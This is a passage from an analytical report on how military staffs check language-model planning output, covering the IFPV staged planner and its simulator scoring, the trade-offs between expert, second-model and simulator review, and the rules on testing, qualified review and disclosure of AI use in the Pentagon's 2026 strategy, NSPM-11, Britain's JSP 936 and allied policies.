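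It generates a plan in four stages. The first agent proposes routes that avoid known threats, the second estimates each route's duration, losses and chance of success, and the third turns the routes into timed actions for every aircraft. A rule-based program then checks resources, timing and the logic of the actions, and returns any violations to the third agent to fix.

The ACTS simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second and uses random draws to decide whether shots hit. The attacking side follows the plan exactly and cannot adapt, so the result reflects the plan rather than changes made during the run. The opponent does adapt, using a version of the language model Qwen3-8B that the team trained on simulator records to predict where the aircraft will go, with most weight on the bombers.

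After many runs, the software scores the plan:

quality = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

Cost combines lost aircraft and ammunition used, and deviation is how far the simulated tracks stray from the planned ones. The three λs are weights that somebody has to choose, and the choice can decide which plan ranks first. Suppose one plan succeeds in 70% of runs at a cost of 0.4, and another in 60% at a cost of 0.2, with no deviation. With all weights set to 1, they score 0.3 and 0.4, so the second wins. If the weight on cost is cut to 0.25, they score 0.6 and 0.55, and the first wins. Choosing the weights means judging how many losses the objective is worth, and a commander should make that judgement. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against overreliance on such metrics, using the US Army's COA-GPT as his main example.

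Huang and colleagues report that, against an opponent without the predictive model, IFPV raised the mission success rate from 72% to 86%, a relative gain of 19.4%, compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. Average aircraft losses fell by 41.7%, from 2.28 to 1.33. Against an opponent with the predictive model, IFPV's plans succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The route-finding stage seems to matter most, since the success rate without it was 65%, lower than for the one-step plan.

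The choice of opponent could matter more than the choice of planner. In the easier scenario, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's plans succeeded in 7% of runs against the opponent without predictions, 4% against the predictive one, and 67% against GLM-5, a general language model. A headquarters that tested those plans against GLM-5 would have approved many bad ones. The paper's abstract claims that the predictive opponent defeated plans 31.8% more often than a traditional rule-based one. In the detailed comparison, however, the average failure rate rises only from 66% to about 72%, a relative increase of 8%.

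The team also compared three rankings of the same seven plans. The human experts and the simulator agreed on five places and differed only on which of the top two plans was better. A language model that read the plans matched the simulator on three places, and it ranked fourth a plan that the simulator put sixth after heavy losses. Huang and colleagues treat the experts' one disagreement as evidence that people cannot fully replace simulation. This assumes the simulator was right, but the experts may have considered something it doesn't model, and seven plans are too few to show which ranking was better.

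The simulator's results also appear inconsistent. The appendix gives 100 repetitions, but a single plan cannot have a success rate of 53.3% over 100 runs, though it could over 15 or 30. With 15 runs, plans at 53.3% and 60% would differ by only one success. If the paper numbers its seven plans consistently, the plan that the simulator ranked last also had the highest success rate against the predictive opponent, at 73%.

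The ACTS simulation is two-dimensional, and a run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. It tracks positions, damage, ammunition and events such as hits, so it cannot test a plan against weather, fuel shortages or the presence of civilians. Its most serious limitation is that it does not check whether the starting picture is correct. If the command centre on the map were really a hospital, a plan to destroy it would get the same score. Few tactical simulations that model more than physics have ever been adequately validated, so a headquarters that wants to rely on one would need to test the simulation as well as the language model.

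### An expert, a second model or a simulator

The three kinds of checker have different strengths and weaknesses, as the evacuation example shows.

| Checker | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | A constraint nobody wrote down, such as a pier that is unusable in a swell; a plan that solves the wrong problem | Errors in long sums; a familiar-looking claim that happens to be false | High for every plan, and few people qualify |
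| Second model | A claim that contradicts a supplied document; an item missing from a checklist | Errors it shares with the first model; anything absent from the documents and the list | Low per plan, plus expert time to test the judge |
| Simulator | A schedule that overruns; two ships that need the same berth; effects of chance | Anything outside its model of the world; false starting data | High to build and validate, low per run |

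A second model is least useful as a check when it comes from the same family as the first, because the two probably learned the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by not having GLM-5 oppose its own plans. Calculation and a rule check may be enough for a routine schedule, with an expert reviewing whatever they flag. It makes more sense to start with the expert when an operation is unusual, because a simulator built for last year's operations may not include what matters in this one.

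A plan based on false information can pass checks by an expert, a second model and a simulator. The expert may believe the information, the second model may find it in the supplied documents, and the simulator will use it in its calculations. Somebody still has to check the information against the original chart or intercept.

### Measured effects and untested advice

Published results support some of these practices. Repeated runs give a more reliable picture than single ones, source tracing finds more hallucinations than a small model does unaided, and staged planning with a rule check produces plans that perform better in IFPV's own simulator. None of these results shows that a real staff acted on fewer bad plans. Blind marking, retesting after updates and keeping records of AI use are sensible and mostly easy to adopt, but nobody seems to have measured their effect in a headquarters.

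Most official and academic advice to the US services belongs to this untested group. A Navy memo of September 2023, reported by Federal News Network, required people to verify and validate what these tools produce. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* is a research question from two Air Force units about how to check whether a model's output meets the intelligence community's analytic standards, so those units evidently had no settled method.

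In *Responsible Integration of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Navy Operational Plan Generation*, a four-page paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Kapiamba, Fouad and Moskowitz (2024) propose a method for assessing and quantifying the risks of using language models to write naval plans. The abstract reports no results. Any such method would need error rates from tests like those described above and a judgement of how serious each kind of error would be.

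Perry, a US Air Force officer, goes further by ranking models. He proposes judging them much as commanders judge a junior lieutenant, by character (ethical alignment), competence and control (whether people can understand and trace the advice). He weights each measure by his own judgement, from 0.8 for privacy to 1.5 for factual accuracy. Because the measures use different scales, he could not apply the weights numerically and compared the models by inspection. He concludes that OpenAI's and Meta's models were the best candidates, but the scores come from a 2024 benchmark of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so this doesn't show which current models are best. The benchmark didn't measure control. Perry proposes two new measures for it, and recommends simulated scenarios, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and interviews with users and developers.

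Most contentiously, he argues that commanders shouldn't expect a model to explain itself during a fight, because people often can't explain their own decisions accurately and pausing to question the model could be fatal. He would rely on thorough vetting beforehand and a log of inputs and outputs for investigators, like an aircraft's flight recorder. This is reasonable when there are only seconds to act, but most of the planning described here allows hours or days, and vetting cannot identify which plan in a hundred contains the serious error. A log showing the source of the pier depth is also more useful if officers can check it before the ship sails than if it is only read at an inquiry.

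## What governments require before officials rely on model output

The United States has few rules requiring anyone to test a model for a particular planning job or check its output before acting on it. Britain's rules are stricter, but its Ministry of Defence admits that it can't yet meet all of them. To help in the case of the Chinese ship, a rule would have had to apply to the people using the model, require a qualified person to review the output, and require a record that AI was involved. Hardly any published rule does all of this.

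### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo ordering every part of the US military to adopt AI faster (Department of War, 2026). The memo binds the department and covers planning. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The public text contains no rule on checking a model's output. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

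The memo holds leaders accountable mainly for speed. Each leading project has one accountable leader, who must show progress every month, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must measure deployment speed, use and effect on missions. The memo doesn't mention error rates, though a sound measure of mission effect would have to include them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which gives commanders a reason to use a model even if their staff doubt it is ready.

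The CDAO must also arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves time for some retesting. At 20 minutes a plan, as in the earlier example, marking 300 plans would take each expert two and a half working weeks. One headquarters could manage that for one narrow use if it had new test cases ready. It would need far more experts to retest 20 uses, and the public memo doesn't require it to do so.

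### Test rules, Navy guidance and Congress

The department's older rules on testing include a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems and a toolkit for generative AI that the CDAO published the same month. The manual is written for acquisition programmes, which differ considerably from a staff officer's use of a general chatbot. The toolkit helps project teams assess risks but doesn't require a headquarters to run any particular test. Both are also the kind of requirement that the Barrier Removal Board could waive. In May 2025 Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half, to 46 people.

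The Navy's September 2023 memo deals more directly with everyday use. It told people to verify model output, advised against using commercial models for operations until the Navy had approved security controls, and held each organisation's leaders responsible for the consequences. It didn't require the person checking to be a domain expert. The memo predates GenAI.mil, and the January strategy orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new policy, so it is unclear how far the Navy's advice still applies.

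Navy Regulations already make a commanding officer's responsibility for the command absolute, so a captain who runs a ship aground on a model's advice is still responsible. But this rule doesn't give the captain a way to know that the depth in an order came from a chatbot.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the department to form a team by June 2026 to write a single framework for assessing AI models, including their performance and testing. The framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive this requirement because it is in a statute. But the requirement applies to models and systems, so a headquarters could use a fully assessed model without anyone checking a particular plan.

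### Which rules reach the Coast Guard

The Coast Guard is a military service, but in peacetime it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and civilian rules on AI apply to part of its work. The main one is M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. It covers "high-impact" AI, roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor its performance, train its operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

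The memo exempts AI that forms part of a national security system. By law, these include systems for intelligence work, for commanding military forces and for classified information, but not routine administrative software. Whether the memo covers a Coast Guard model therefore depends on the system it is part of. A model that recommends where to search for a missing trawler, on an ordinary unclassified network, would probably be covered and probably be high-impact, because lives depend on it. The same model would be exempt inside a classified command system.

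The Secretary of Homeland Security is also an addressee of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security. The Coast Guard can therefore come under either set of rules, and its staff need to know which one applies to the tool they are using.

### What the June memorandum replaced

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and "associated guidance". The guidance issued with Biden's memorandum included a framework that set minimum practices, including realistic testing, operator training and clear human accountability, for high-impact military and intelligence uses. The framework also barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely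 on AI output without warning readers of this.

That warning rule is the closest the US came to a disclosure duty that would have covered the Chinese ship report. In a September letter to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, three senators criticised the revocation of Biden's memorandum, according to Gulf News. But the revocation can't explain the ship case if the dates are right, because Lillis and Cohen place the false report in the spring and the memorandum was in force until June. Either the analyst broke the warning rule, or it didn't apply because the chatbot had also worked from real intelligence. The word "solely" left a wide loophole, since almost any analyst can claim to have contributed something.

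The new memorandum's aims include robust and controllable systems and clear lines of accountability, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Edwards lists accountability as one of the policy's four "pillars" and describes it as a ban on using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, along with protection for privacy and civil liberties. These limits are important, but they don't determine who is responsible for a wrong cargo or an unworkable evacuation schedule.

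### Whether the US has a single standard for checking

After the ship story, CNN's sources said that the US had no common standard for checking AI output, but other outlets differ on the scope of this claim. The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* applies it to information from AI in general. The Maritime Executive limits it to joint guidelines for catching mistakes when the military identifies and selects targets. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports only that checking practices vary between organisations.

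The public documents support the broad claim that there is no common standard for when officials may rely on model output. The January strategy doesn't contain one, the civilian rules exempt national security systems, the Navy wrote its own guidance, and the framework that Congress ordered isn't due until next year. The strategy also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't rule out an unpublished standard. If one exists, it is having little effect, because CNN's sources, who are experienced officials, evidently hadn't heard of it.

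There is no single standard for AI, but Intelligence Community Directive 203, which predates chatbots, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain uncertainty, whatever tool they use. An analyst who followed it would have had to go back to the manifest and the intercepts. The directive has no rules specific to language models, such as a duty to mark which sentences came from one.

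The September reporting seems to have led to calls for investigation but no new rule. The senators asked for unrestricted access for the inspectors general and more public disclosure of their findings.

### Britain's JSP 936

The most demanding published rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It expressly covers tools for developing courses of action and planning logistics, and warns that credible but wrong output from language models may mislead people into poor decisions.

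The directive requires documents and images made with the help of AI to state clearly that AI was used. It does this itself in a note under the foreword, which says that AI helped to produce the foreword and cover page and that people alone wrote the rest. If the Chinese ship report had carried such a statement, its readers would have known from the start that AI was used, which officials learned only just before the operation. But a label on the whole document doesn't show which claims to check, and readers will soon stop noticing it if nearly every document carries one because somebody used a model to tidy the grammar. For high-risk products, the directive also recommends, but doesn't require, that the person who owns the risk be able to see how the AI was developed, used and tested, which would help more than a label.

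For testing, teams must set performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the system and show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, that it meets them. Where the system replaces or supports human judgement, they must consider whether the existing performance standard is still acceptable. In the evacuation example, this would mean finding out how often staff write unworkable schedules before deciding how often the model may do so. The directive sets no figures for these requirements.

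Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper oversight. The organisation's executive board must also send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. For each agreed use of a system, somebody must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. Staff who work with AI must be suitably qualified and experienced for their roles. This last requirement is stronger than anything in the Pentagon's public strategy, but someone can be qualified to run a planning tool without knowing the harbour concerned.

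Riskier projects need approval from higher up:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide committee, for example |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

The weak point is that teams rate the remaining risk on the assumption that their safeguards work as intended. If a team lists "an officer reviews every plan" as a safeguard and assumes the officer catches the errors, a dangerous tool can get a moderate rating and never reach the committee. In the earlier example of a reviewer who caught 60 errors in 100, review cut the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to 4.5%. A team could use a measured figure like that in the assessment, but would have to run the experiment first.

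The directive also leaves a gap around ordinary office software. It exempts tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from the resulting material is low, although users remain responsible for checking the output. The exemption clearly covers an officer drafting a leave notice and should not cover one drafting an evacuation order, but the officer is probably the only person who knows what the tool is being used for.

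The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams can tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. According to the UK Defence Journal, every major organisation in the ministry has since appointed its senior officer. In its own report on these officers, the Ministry of Defence still calls JSP 936 its principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) goes through the directive's requirements to identify the difficulties of putting them into practice. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

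### Australia, Canada and NATO

Australia's policy on responsible AI in government requires agencies to name accountable officials, but it exempts the defence portfolio. Defence scientists published a method for ethical AI in 2021, but it is only advisory. The policy encourages corporate bodies to follow it but does not require them to, and these include civil bodies such as the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, which coordinates search and rescue.

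Canada's directive on automated decision-making is binding, but it covers administrative decisions about people, such as benefit claims, and exempts national security systems. A separate federal guide advises staff to check generative AI output and to be open about using it.

NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including human responsibility, traceability and reliability. These are political commitments, and each country applies them through its own rules. As far as the public documents show, if a British officer and an American officer in the same NATO headquarters each drafted half of a plan with the same model, only the British half would need a statement that AI was used.

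| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it require a qualified reviewer? | Does it require a record that AI was used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War strategy | Yes, within the department | No | No |
| US Navy memo, 2023 | Unclear since January 2026 | Users must check; no expertise specified | Not on each document |
| US civilian high-impact rules | Yes, except for national security systems | Trained operators and human oversight | An inventory of uses, not a label on each document |
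| Ministry of Defence directive (JSP 936) | Yes, with tailoring | Staff qualified for their roles | Yes, on each product |
| Australian government policy | Not on defence | Not for defence | Not for defence |
| Canadian federal guide | No | Advises checking | Advises openness |
| NATO principles | Politically only | No | Traceability in principle |

### Georgetown's proposals

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed rules for commanders who use AI for decision support. The rules are not binding, but they cover what military units should do, which most of the official documents leave to the units themselves. Commanders would decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system. Operators would be thoroughly trained in what it can and can't do, and those involved in lethal operations would take an exam for a formal qualification. Units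 would go through regular certification. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer to spread knowledge, report incidents and record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already do for accidents.

The value of the qualification depends on what the examination tests. Consultants who had a short briefing on GPT-4 did worse on a misleading task than those who had none, and training has not reliably prevented automation bias. Asking officers to define a hallucination would probably achieve little. The examination could instead give them a plausible evacuation order with five planted errors, and the charts and tide tables to check it against, which would at least show who finds the errors. CSET also limits the examination to lethal operations, so staff who plan rescues would have the training but no formal test.

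Certification has to happen as often as the models change. A unit that certifies once a year but changes models every three months spends nine months of the year using models it never certified with. The Pentagon's 30-day target makes this worse. A shorter recertification at each model change would solve the problem, though it would take some staff time.

Keeping incident records may be the most valuable of these ideas and is probably the cheapest. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many other hallucinations CNN's source was referring to. If an officer logged every error that reviewers caught, the unit would have some idea of which tasks the model handles badly. The log would still miss the errors that nobody caught, and people will report their own mistakes only if doing so doesn't end their careers.

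### The dispute over speed

Officials who want faster adoption see delay itself as a danger. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report that Michael has also argued that the department has long made too little use of AI. They see the current push as a change in who holds the authority to decide. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing and contracting as operational risks.

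Newer models generally make fewer errors, so a long approval process can keep staff using a worse one. Suppose the old model gets 10% of its recommendations wrong, the new one gets 2% wrong, and a headquarters asks for 1,000 a month. A six-month delay would then lead to 480 extra wrong recommendations, counted before review. Some of the barriers on Hegseth's list also have little to do with accuracy. Releasing supply data to a planning tool, for instance, could improve its answers.

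But this calculation requires the two error rates, which only testing provides. A new model may also be better on average but worse at the one task a headquarters cares about. Treating test and evaluation as one more barrier therefore removes the evidence of whether speed helps.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) criticises NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. EPIC, a civil liberties group, thinks the memorandum supports constitutional rights and privacy in words only, according to its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI is leaving Americans exposed. Two Council on Foreign Relations experts take a more mixed view in *What Trump's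 National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* and suggest what Congress should do next.

The most important objection for planning came from a CNN source who was discussing targeting. The Hindustan Times quotes this person as saying there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Planning has the same problem, because "in the loop" describes both an officer who approves a 40-page evacuation order without opening a single source and a harbour pilot who checks the chart and finds that the pier has four metres of water. JSP 936 partly separates these cases by requiring projects to state where people are involved and who is accountable, but the project team still decides what the reviewer does. A headquarters could close the gap by adding a line to the order where the reviewer records which claims they checked and against what.
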